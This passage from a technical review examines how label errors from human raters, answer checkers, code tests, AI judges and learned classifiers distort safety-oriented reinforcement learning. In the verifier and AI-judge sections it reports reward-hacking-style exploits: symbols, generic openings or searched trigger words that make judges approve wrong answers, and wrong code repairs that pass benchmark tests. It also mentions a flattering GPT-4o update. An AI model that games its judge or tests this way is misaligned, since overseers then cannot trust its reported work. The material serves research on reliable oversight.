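Safe steps also appear in safe segments, so enough data can correct many of these errors. But according to Chirra and colleagues' analysis, only single-step segments guarantee that none remain. They used single steps in their driving tasks and in the two families of tasks with small obstacles, and whole episodes in the rest. In the driving tasks, the untrained agent drove so badly that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe, leaving nothing to learn from. Labelling single steps takes people the most work, so human evaluators would have been least practical in the tasks that used them, and the simulated evaluator was most convenient there.

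Theory can depend even more heavily on a perfect labeller. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, prove that their algorithm never takes an unsafe action, even during training, provided it starts with one policy that is known to be safe. It queries an oracle, an idealised labeller that always returns the true verdict on an action in a state. From the labelled data $D$, the algorithm keeps every candidate safety rule $f$ that fits all the labels $c$ so far:

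$$\mathcal{V}(D) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : f(s,a) = c \ \text{ for every } (s,a,c) \in D \}$$

Apart from the initial policy, which is known to be safe, the agent may follow only policies that every rule in this set permits. If every label is correct, the set contains the true rule, so every policy the agent may follow is safe. But a single wrong label removes the true rule, and the proof no longer applies.

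Bennett and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs. Suppose that the candidate rules all have the form "stay at least so many centimetres from the edge", and that the correct minimum is 30. If the owner mistakenly labels a position 10 centimetres from the edge as safe, the algorithm discards every rule that demands more than 10, including the correct one. Even if each label had only an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 labels were all correct would be about 0.004%. The theorem is useful for showing how few queries an algorithm needs when the labels are reliable, but it can't guarantee the safety of a robot with a human labeller.

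### People who watch the agent

People have time to give only a limited number of labels. Bennett and colleagues therefore want the agent to ask for as few labels as possible, and only between episodes. That way, nobody has to watch every action live, as the overseers did in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments. Bennett and colleagues also prefer a plain "safe" or "unsafe" to a numerical score, because people find it more natural. Chirra and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people are less consistent when they give numbers.

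Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information than numerical scores, though. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which a straight line separates safe from unsafe situations. If the labelled examples form one safe cluster and one unsafe cluster, the line could be anywhere in the gap between them, even if every label is correct. An algorithm with numerical scores could estimate the line's position by extrapolation, even if the scores were somewhat inaccurate. With only yes-or-no verdicts, it needs labels for situations in the gap, which are the borderline cases that people probably judge least reliably.

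Experiments on unsafe behaviour that use real human labels rarely measure how good the labels are. Low and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each of three training runs, a person watched recordings of 100 trajectories and marked whether the runner fell within 150 steps. They switched off the task reward, so only these labels guided the training. Low and colleagues' final agent stayed upright in 66.7% of the test recordings, compared with 50% for Chirra and colleagues' method and 33.3% for a simpler baseline. The results varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for the best method, so the ranking is tentative.

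Low and colleagues give no error or agreement rate for the labelling of falls, although a fall is about as easy to see as an unsafe event can be. They also used human judgement to measure success at the end. The annotator didn't know which method had produced a recording, which prevents favouritism, but someone who regularly overlooked one kind of fall in training would presumably overlook it again in the test.

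ReQueST, a method introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan, Levine and colleagues, 2019), makes collecting such labels less dangerous. People judge behaviour generated by a learned simulator, so the agent doesn't have to do anything dangerous to have it labelled. The original experiments used simulated users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applied the method with data entirely from human contractors, on a task in which the agent collects objects in a three-dimensional world. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than any simulated labeller can provide that human labels are good enough for this kind of task, although it measures the labels only through the agent's behaviour.

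### People who rate language models

Language-model developers have used human labels on a much larger scale. Contracted annotators usually see two or more answers to the same request and choose the best one. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, 2022) reports about 63% agreement between researchers at Anthropic and the company's crowdworkers.

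These figures are lower than they look, since two people who flipped coins would agree half the time. Suppose that every pair of answers has a clear winner and that each labeller picks the wrong one with probability $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% then corresponds to an error rate of about 16% per labeller, and 63% to about 25%. Real error rates could be lower, because some disagreement concerns taste or values, as it probably did in the DICES ratings. They could also be higher, because mistakes that both labellers make count as agreement. The two studies are several years old, and their annotators judged answers from much weaker models. As answers get longer and more technical, annotators will probably find errors harder to spot.

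Researchers can measure label errors more directly in mathematics, because a step in an argument is either valid or not. PRM800K contains human judgements of individual steps in solutions written by a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on automatic verification in the training of language models, cites a study that found about 20% of these labels to be wrong. That is close to the error rate the agreement figures suggest, although the tasks are very different and the match may be a coincidence.

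Users' ratings cost the least to collect of any human labels, because people give them while using a product. Users know best whether they liked an answer, but they often can't tell whether it was true, and they rate it before any later harm appears. They are therefore likely to miss bad answers that are pleasant, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Users also choose which answers to rate, so even a very large number of ratings may not represent ordinary use.

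### Labels computed from other tasks

A program can also work out labels from what an agent has already learned. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that learn several tasks in the same environment, such as finding the way to different places. Some actions, like bumping into a wall, are bad whatever the destination. For each task $i$ that the agent has already learned, the program calculates how much worse an action is than the best one available:

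$$w_i(s,a) = \left| \frac{Q_i^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')} \right|$$

Here $Q_i^*$ is the action value under the best policy for task $i$. A score of 0 means that no action is better. If the best action has a positive value, a score of 0.9 means that the scored action gives up 90% of that value. The program averages the scores across tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of consistency, which equals 1 when all the scores are the same. This measure is the normalised entropy of the softmax of the scores. If the product exceeds a threshold that the user chooses, the program treats the action as undesirable.

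This takes no human labour and no extra interaction with the environment, but the labels can only reflect harm that the earlier tasks penalised. If no earlier reward penalised the noise a robot makes, the method misses every noisy action. It can also raise false alarms, because its consistency test is quite weak. The table applies the published formulas to two invented actions.

| | Score in task A | Score in task B | Score in task C | Average | Consistency | Product |
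| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly bad in every task | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Very bad in two tasks, best in the third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program would mark both actions as undesirable, although the second is the right action in task C. If an agent later learned a task similar to C, its best action would be labelled undesirable. Only a threshold between 0.56 and 0.60 would separate the two actions. Karimpanal and colleagues note that a lower threshold selects more actions and may make the agent more conservative, and that the benefit depends heavily on how correct the transferred knowledge is. They use the selected actions to steer the agent's exploration and leave the reward for the new task unchanged. Such labels seem best suited to obvious physical hazards that many tasks share.

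### Answer checkers and automatic tests

A verifier is a program or model that automatically accepts or rejects an output during training. The simplest verifiers compare an answer with an answer key or run code against tests. They cost very little per label, but they can check only what their makers built into them. Verifiers treat correct outputs as desirable, so a false alarm is the rejection of a correct output (a "false negative" in the literature on verifiers), and a miss is the acceptance of an incorrect one.

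Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many studies. The table gives the rates that most clearly separate the two kinds of error. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AceMath-7B-RM is a model trained to score mathematical solutions.

| Verifier | Material | Correct outputs rejected (false alarms) | Incorrect outputs accepted (misses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
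| Rule-based checkers | Mathematics, averages | 7–14% | Rare |
| Rule-based checkers | General science | 42–65% | No rate given |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Solutions with artificially corrupted negatives | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because a correct answer can take many forms and the rules cover only some of them. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Small differences in configuration can change many verdicts. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. Two configurations of the same software library gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers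 in a format it was supposed to handle. Developers could fix many of these errors with little effort, but they first have to examine the rejected answers.

These checkers also occasionally accept wrong answers. The same audit found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small relative error. That tolerance makes sense for measurements but not for counting problems.

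The share of a verifier's acceptances or rejections that are wrong depends on how good the trained model is, as well as on the verifier, so it is easy to misread. At the error rates in the two MATH-500 rows, if a model solves 30% of the problems, about 48% of the answers that the judge accepts are wrong, while only 4% of those that the rule-based checker rejects are right. If the model solves 90%, about 4% of the judge's acceptances are wrong and 48% of the checker's rejections are right. This helps to explain how 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in another audit could be correct. That figure doesn't mean that the checker rejected 38.5% of all correct answers.

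The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in 62% of a sample of reference answers for converting questions into database queries. One study deliberately used a model's answers that had been marked wrong as bad labels, but 16.4% of them were correct, because the key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form.

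Tests of computer code tend to err the other way, by accepting faulty programs, because they check a program only on certain inputs. When researchers expanded the HumanEval tests eightyfold, the measured success rates of models fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. The original tests for MBPP, another set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that an extended set rejected. But inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. The extended tests had wrongly rejected the others, so a disagreement between two verifiers doesn't show which one is mistaken.

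The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software, accept some wrong repairs and reject some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack in which a program repeatedly searched for a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% on a single attempt. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI picked the problems most likely to have such faults, so the figure doesn't hold for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share would be about 16%. Developers use the benchmark to measure models rather than train them, but they use similar tests as training rewards, where a test that rejects a correct repair would lower the reward for good work.

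### AI judges

Developers increasingly use another language model as the labeller when no rule or test can determine whether an output is good. This model may compare the output with a reference answer, score it against a rubric (a list of criteria for that kind of task), or apply a general written principle. It can recognise an unusual but correct answer and assess qualities such as tact. Running it costs more than applying a rule but far less than paying a person.

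Judges often accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, the judge in the table accepted a third of the wrong answers, whereas the rule-based checker accepted none. The studies in Gupta and Joshi's review also found that judges can approve an output for reasons unrelated to its content. Some judges accepted a single colon as an answer. When researchers submitted isolated symbols or generic openings such as "Thought process:" in place of an answer, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6%. All four models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the best judges available now. Still, judges of the same generation can differ widely, and the larger models didn't reliably make fewer of these errors.

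These were deliberate attacks, and the error rate on ordinary answers may be much lower. In a later study, researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for words that would make it approve a wrong answer. With these words, judges approved more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With words that might realistically appear at the end of an answer, the rate was 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. The lower rates are more relevant to an agent that has not yet learned to exploit its judge.

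Not every verifier accepts too much. AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct solutions and accepted only 2% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule, a test or a model. That seems right, but it is still a reasonable first guess that a rule-based checker is more likely to reject good work and a general-purpose judge to accept bad work.

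Taking a vote among several AI judges corrects fewer errors than it would if the judges made their mistakes independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judges together carried only about as much information as two independent votes. The models probably make many of the same mistakes because they share much of their training data and many tendencies. Nine judges cost nine times as much as one and may still agree strongly on a wrong verdict.

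A judge's error rate also changes during training, because the agent's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without access to reference answers that failed to reject 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes look more like good work. The verifier also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Developers who test a judge only before training could therefore get a good result and still end up with mostly wrong labels on the outputs that matter most.

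### Who writes the standard

Most labellers apply a standard that somebody else wrote. Dataset authors write the answer keys, and benchmark designers write the cost functions and set the limits. Some details of these standards are arbitrary. In the navigation tasks that Haroon and Fleming used, a labeller who applies the limit perfectly labels an episode with a cost of 25 safe and a nearly identical episode with a cost of 26 unsafe.

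Formal mathematics gives the clearest example of a reliable labeller applying a wrong standard. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, is about as reliable as a labeller can be at judging whether a proof establishes a given statement. But someone first has to translate the problem into a formal statement. If the translation is wrong, Lean may accept a proof of something trivial, or the model may be left with a statement that nobody can prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults of these and similar kinds, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof.

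Letting a language model set the standard is cheaper but currently risky. When researchers had models write additional tests to catch errors that existing tests missed, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and wrongly rejected the reference solution. Rubrics can also contain wrong criteria.

Developers write the standards for the general conduct of their AI assistants. OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024 and has revised it several times since. It said that researchers and data labellers would use the document as a guideline when creating training data from human feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare two answers using a principle from a short list, and used its choices in place of human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic published a much longer constitution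 for its Claude models in January 2026. The company says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

The labels depend on more than the published standard. Human annotators usually also work from more detailed instructions, and an AI judge's interpretation of the standard depends on its training. When one company writes the standard, trains the judge and then trains another model on the judge's verdicts, the judge and the model may both misread the standard in the same way. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that either interprets it as intended.

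## How a classifier learns label errors and extends them

Most of the verdicts that change an agent's reward come from the classifier, not the labeller. In the Atari game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues' classifier learned from 20,000 labelled frames and then judged an agent for at least 16 million, or about 800 for each labelled frame. No person checked these later verdicts. The effect of a wrong label on the agent depends on what the classifier learns from it. The classifier may follow the correct labels on similar frames instead, or it may repeat the mistake in every similar situation.

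### Scattered errors and consistent errors

A fitting algorithm builds a decision tree from the top down. It starts with all the labelled pairs, tries the available yes-or-no questions, and keeps the one that best separates desirable from undesirable pairs. It then repeats this within each of the two groups. A group that it doesn't divide further is called a leaf, and the tree assigns the most common label in the leaf to every future pair that lands there.

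To compare questions, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs labelled undesirable. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when all the labels agree. The gain of a question is the amount by which it lowers the average impurity. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, worked out what happens to the gain if every label has the same probability $\eta$ of being wrong. With enough data,

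$$\text{gain with errors} = (1-2\eta)^2 \times \text{gain without errors}$$

At an error rate of 20%, every gain shrinks to 36% of its original size, so the same question still has the largest gain and the algorithm builds the same tree.

Each leaf then takes the majority label of its pairs, much like a panel of labellers voting, except that the votes come from many similar pairs with one label each. Suppose that 30% of labels are wrong at random and that all the pairs in a leaf are truly of one kind. A leaf with a single pair is wrong 30% of the time, a leaf with five pairs 16% of the time, and a leaf with 51 pairs about 0.1% of the time. Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues are consistent with this. On artificial data, leaves of 50 examples were enough to cope with 30% wrong labels, while trees with very small leaves did badly even with 20,000 training examples. On real data the trees were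 less robust. The accuracy of a spam-detection tree fell from 89% to 87% with 20% of labels wrong, and to 80% with 40% wrong.

So for a tree, keeping the model simple means keeping the leaves large. Carmel and Katz's trees have large leaves on average, with about 200 labelled pairs in each of the Snake tree's 106 leaves and about 375 in each of the Traffic Control tree's 256. Some leaves must be much smaller than that, but scattered mistakes in the labels would probably have done little damage.

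Neural networks also tolerate random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this on reward models, which are networks that learn from people's judgements to score a language model's outputs. With a quarter of the training labels replaced by arbitrary ones, average accuracy on one benchmark was 80%. It was 76% with half replaced, 72% with three quarters, and 53%, roughly chance, with all of them. Some arbitrary labels are right by luck, so fewer labels were wrong than were replaced. The reward models also coped well with a uniform shift of the rating scale, which the paper calls systematic noise, but such a shift doesn't single out any particular kind of output.

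Real datasets may contain enough errors for this tolerance to matter. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a large set of human judgements about chatbot answers, have unreliable labels, compared with 3.6% in the smaller HelpSteer set. The 39% may include many comparisons on which careful people would disagree. If 39% of labels were wrong at random, Ghosh and colleagues' bound for leaves suggests that a classifier would need about 20 times as many examples as with perfect labels. But the 2026 paper argues that the errors depend on the example, and that reward models memorise the wrong patterns in them.

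A consistent mistake doesn't average out, because similar pairs carry the same mistake. Suppose 2% of Traffic Control's 96,000 labels, or 1,920, are wrong. If the errors are scattered, correct labels outnumber them in almost every leaf. But if they all concern one unusual traffic pattern that occurs in only 2,500 pairs, 77% of the labels for that pattern are wrong. A question that isolates the pattern will have a high gain, so the algorithm is likely to find it and create a leaf with the wrong verdict. The verdict depends on the error rate within the leaf, which can be high even when the overall rate is low. Collecting more labels from the same labeller would only make the wrong rule more precise.

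*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) compares label errors that depend on an example's features with errors that don't, for classifiers in general. In the paper's theory, if there are two possible labels and errors are independent of the features, an ideal classifier withstands them until half the labels are wrong. When errors depend on the features, accuracy can drop at a much lower error rate. In tests with small neural networks on artificial data, the worst pattern of errors caused a significant loss of accuracy when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

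Surprisingly, label errors were worst when they fell on clear cases. Mistakes about borderline cases only blur a boundary that was already uncertain, but mistakes about clear cases can create a boundary where none should be. Careful human labellers probably make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so their errors are somewhat less worrying than those from scripted rules and shared misconceptions, which can get a clear case wrong every time.

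The effect was much weaker on photographs. Oyen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, to test four training methods designed for noisy labels. On average across their main results, errors tied to an image's appearance lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points more than errors tied to its class when 20% of the labels were wrong, and by one point more when 40% were wrong. So a systematic error does the most harm when it dominates some recognisable region of the data, and it isn't always worse than a random one.

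Chirra and colleagues label whole segments, so safe steps in unsafe segments are mislabelled. They prove that the ideal classifier for such labels calls a safe step unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The classifier therefore gets a safe step wrong if it usually precedes an accident, but may get it right if it occurs in both kinds of segment.

Reusing a classifier passes its errors on to new agents. Chirra and colleagues trained a simple simulated robot to move around a circle, then used the cost function learned from that robot's labels to train a robot with a different body. The second robot earned an average return of 2.00 and broke the safety rule on 0.18% of steps. With the true cost function, it earned 2.69 and broke the rule on 0.63% of steps. The lower reward and fewer violations are consistent with inherited false alarms, but each average comes from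 only three runs.

### What the trees of Carmel and Katz learned

The Aurora tree reached over 99.5% accuracy with a depth of nine questions. Carmel and Katz describe two important paths through it. If the agent raises its sending rate, the tree always labels the behaviour "desirable". Otherwise, it labels the behaviour "undesirable" when four particular entries in the ten-step window of sending ratios are each below 1.195 and the average of three entries is below 1.2. The labelling rule required all ten entries to be below 1.2, so the tree largely reproduces the rule that produced its labels.

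Carmel and Katz interpret the two numbers as significant thresholds between good and bad network conditions. The tree is weak evidence for this, because it learned which conditions are good entirely from the labels. If the labelling rule had used 1.4, the tree's threshold would presumably have been near 1.4.

The 99.5% measures agreement with the labeller, which a tree can achieve without identifying harm. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong in a consistent way, and a tree reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. It scores 100% but is wrong about 5% of the pairs. If the wrong labels are scattered instead, a tree that ignores the mistakes and is right about every pair scores only 95%. A high score may therefore mean that the tree has copied the labeller's mistakes, and engineers need labels from a better source to find out whether it has.

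A model can correctly identify which behaviour is unsafe and still misjudge how unsafe it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes this problem in learned cost models, which estimate the amount of harm so that training can keep the average below a limit. In an invented example with a limit of 25, nine drives have a true cost of 10 each and a tenth ends in a crash that costs 400, so the average is 49. A cost model that gives the crash a cost of 40 puts every drive on the correct side of the limit, but its average is 13, so the policy looks safe. Li and colleagues argue that real costs often include a few very high values like this because one violation tends to set off others. A standard cost model tends to miss these high values.

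The Aurora tree also extends the labelling rule in unintended ways. The path that Carmel and Katz give doesn't test four of the window's ten entries. If the sending ratio jumped in one of those four, the rule would label a cut desirable, but the tree, read literally, would label it undesirable. Each entry moves one place along the window at every step, so a single large disturbance would pass through both tested and untested positions. The tree's label for the same cut would switch back and forth several times before the disturbance left the window.

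A bigger limitation is that the tree's features don't include latency. Suppose that Aurora sends 10% more packets than the link can carry, and a router stores the excess in a long queue. No packets are lost, so the sending ratio stays near 1.1 while latency climbs. Cutting the sending rate is the right response, and the labelling rule wouldn't mark it as undesirable, because the rule applies only when latency is very low. But the tree would, because it treats this situation like a clear network. Better labels couldn't fix this, because the tree would still lack the feature that the labeller used to tell the two situations apart.

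Such cases must have been rare in the log. If the accuracy figure covers all 22,000 or so pairs, the tree's output differed from at most about 110 labels. But such cases could become more common in retraining, since an agent that loses reward for cutting its rate may more often send too much.

In Snake, the features include nearby obstacles, but a simple tree barely uses them. The top three levels of the tree reach a balanced accuracy of 94.8%, mainly by comparing the snake's direction with its action and with the position of the apple. Obstacles matter only further down, presumably, as Carmel and Katz say, because the snake is seldom near one. An engineer who kept only the top three levels would have a tree that is easy to read and hardly affected by random errors. But that tree could also penalise the snake for turning away from a wall, which saves it from a loss of 100 points. A simple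 tree leaves out rare exceptions along with rare mistakes, because a small group of unusual labels has the same effect on the fitting algorithm whether the labels are right or wrong.

Well-chosen features make this trade-off easier. Carmel and Katz fitted a Traffic Control tree using the grammar they had written for Snake, and it needed a depth of 20 to reach 98% balanced accuracy. With the original Traffic Control grammar, the tree reached over 99% at a depth of 10. Deeper trees usually have fewer examples in each leaf, so poorly chosen features probably also make a tree more vulnerable to random errors.

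When labels are few, the result also depends on which examples are labelled. Haroon and Fleming trained policies on trajectories selected using 50 to 400 labels, all of them correct. The number of safe tasks stayed between 11 and 13 out of 15. But when they repeated the process with a different sample of 100 labels, only about 61% of the tasks that were safe under at least one sample were safe under both. In the Swimmer task, the cost ranged from 21 to 174 across label budgets.

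### False alarms when harm is rare

A classifier with a low error rate can still direct most of its penalties at good behaviour. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows its results over 1,000,000 training steps, first when 1% of the steps are harmful and then when the agent has improved and only 0.1% are.

| | 1% of steps harmful | 0.1% of steps harmful |
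| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful steps | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalties for harmful steps | 9,900 | 990 |
| Penalties for good steps | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| All penalties | 19,800 | 10,980 |
| Share of penalties that fall on good steps | 50% | 91% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns, but false alarms make up a larger share of the penalties when undesirable behaviour is rarer. A tenfold drop in undesirable behaviour is realistic, since the undesirable ratio in Traffic Control fell by about 89%. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, catastrophic actions fell from one in 166 observations to about one in 100,000 as the agent learned. At the error rates in the table, 99.9% of the alarms would then have been false.

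This problem can easily go unnoticed in an accuracy test on the labelled pairs. Aurora's training data contained about 11,000 pairs of each kind, and on a set balanced like that, only 1% of this classifier's alarms would be false.

Engineers who used the classifier to measure progress would also underestimate the agent's improvement. The classifier flags 1.98% of steps in the first column and 1.10% in the second, a fall of about 45%, while the true rate of harmful steps falls by 90%. If the engineers responded by making the modifier harsher, they would mostly increase the penalties on good actions.

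The 91% is a share of the penalties. A good step is still flagged only 1% of the time on average. However, the fitted tree always gives the same output for the same state-action pair, so it penalises some good actions every time and others never. The penalties therefore don't act like small random noise that the agent can ignore. Even if the original label errors were random, any that the tree learns become systematic errors in the reward.

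### Labels from an earlier agent

The 2017 experiments of Saunders and colleagues provide an early and unusually detailed account of these problems. In each game, one of the researchers oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. Whenever the overseer blocked an action, the program substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. It also stored each frame with the agent's proposed action and a label showing whether the overseer had blocked it. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict these decisions. They set its threshold to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms, and it took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

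In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well and never caused a catastrophe. About 120 examples of catastrophic actions were enough for Pong. The same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one trained to seek them out.

Road Runner was harder, because the agent could lose a life on the first level in many different ways. The early Blocker kept deaths very low for much of training. After 16 million frames, the agent reached situations unlike the labelled ones, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 without oversight.

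The system was 20 times safer after 20 minutes of corrections, a large enough improvement that the corrections probably helped. They may account for all of it, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show that. Saunders and colleagues don't report a control in which they retrained the Blocker on the uncorrected labels. A neural network can turn out differently each time it is trained, and a new agent might not have found the situations that defeated the old Blocker. They also don't say how many labels they changed, or whether the mistakes had anything to do with the late failure.

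The timing of the failure suggests that correct labels alone aren't enough, because a labeller can only judge what the current agent does, and training changes the agent. Waiting for a better agent before collecting labels isn't practical, because a good agent rarely does anything wrong. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if the Pong agent had already known how to avoid catastrophes, the overseer would have needed about 110 days to see 120 of them.

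Carmel and Katz also took their labelled pairs for Aurora and Snake from the training of ordinary agents, then used the trees to judge agents that were learning to avoid the labelled behaviour. Testing a tree on held-out pairs from the same log wouldn't show whether it still works for the new agent, because those pairs also come from the ordinary agent.

The opposite gap, too few labels on unsafe states, is just as serious. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* compares ReQueST with methods that collect labels only on states the agent has visited. Agents trained with those methods seldom visited unsafe states during training, so their reward models didn't learn to recognise them, and the agents often crashed when deployed. Chirra and colleagues also expect the most errors in unfamiliar states, and their program requests new labels when the agent reaches them.

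The correct label for an old example can change with the agent. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) examines a common method of labelling each step in a language model's reasoning by whether the model goes on to reach the right answer. A weak model often goes wrong after a correct step, so many of its correct steps get bad labels, while a stronger model recovers from more of its mistakes, so more of its mistaken steps get good labels. A classifier trained on the weak model's labels could therefore continue to penalise correct steps after the model has learned to reach the right answer from them.

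## How a wrong penalty or a missed harm changes what the agent learns

A reward modifier works by changing which action earns the agent the most reward. A label error therefore does lasting damage only if it changes which action earns the most, and that also depends on how the other actions are labelled. A missed harm that would do no lasting damage on its own can do so if a harmless action is also wrongly penalised.

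### One choice, two label errors

In a hypothetical case, an agent chooses once among three acts. One harmful act earns 6, a good act earns 5, and another harmful act earns 4. Trained on these rewards, the agent picks the harmful act that earns 6. Engineers then retrain it with α = 0.1, which cuts the reward for a flagged act to a tenth of its original value.

| Labels | First harmful act | Good act | Second harmful act | Agent's choice | Measured undesirable ratio |
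| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No modifier | 6 | 5 | 4 | First harmful act | 100% |
| All correct | 0.6 | 5 | 0.4 | Good act | 0% |
| Miss on the second harmful act | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | Good act | 0% |
| False alarm on the good act | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | First harmful act | 100% |
| Both errors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | Second harmful act | 0% |

With both errors, the agent moves from one harm to the other, and the measured ratio falls to zero because the classifier doesn't count the second harm. The ratio would also fall to zero if the agent switched to the good act. The reward falls to 4 instead of 5, but engineers who expect better conduct to lower the reward can't know that 5 was available.

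The false alarm is the more harmful error here, because without it the agent would choose the good act despite the miss. If the engineers corrected only the miss, the agent would go back to the first harmful act and the measured ratio would return to 100%. They might well conclude that the correction had been a mistake. A miss alone can lead the agent to choose the missed harmful act if that act earns more than any good act, as the second harmful act would if it earned 5.5.

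The table assumes that the agent ends up with the highest-paying act. In practice training moves towards it gradually and can get stuck on the way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this process for policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. The policy has a score for each possible output and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, the score of an output $y$ changes at the rate

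$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the output, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $V$ is the average reward the policy currently earns. An output gains probability if it earns more than the average, and it gains faster if the agent already produces it often.

If an output's wrong reward is below the agent's initial average, the error usually does no harm, because the output wasn't going to gain probability anyway. The exception is an error on the output that is truly the best, which is where the false alarm falls in the table.

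A wrong reward for an output that the agent almost never produces also has little effect at first. However, the guarantee covers a longer training run only if the output is exponentially rarer. A rare missed harm might therefore matter in a long training run even if it doesn't in a short one.

Shang and colleagues prove that some false alarms speed up training. Suppose an agent gives a mediocre answer 90% of the time, a bad one 9% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, and that the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.46, so the mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of 0.036 and the best answer's at only 0.0054. If a false alarm cuts the reward for the mediocre answer to 0.05, the average falls to 0.055, and the mediocre answer's score now falls while the best answer's rises. By the same mechanism, an inflated reward for a poor output can slow training even if it isn't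 the highest reward, because the agent can spend a long time on that output before moving on.

These proofs cover a simple policy that responds to a single prompt and is trained with exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They adjusted the standard accuracy score for reward models to account for how harmful each error is. The new scores usually predicted performance after training better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The categories of error therefore seem to be real, but nobody can yet use them to predict reliably which label errors will do little damage in training.

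### A detour in Snake

In a task with many steps, an agent will still take a good action that a false alarm penalises if the action's benefit outweighs the penalty. Under Snake's published rewards, turning away from the apple earns 2 points less than going straight on (−1 instead of +1), and dying loses 100 points. If we ignore discounting and later rewards, the turn is worth taking when it lowers the risk of death by more than 2 percentage points.

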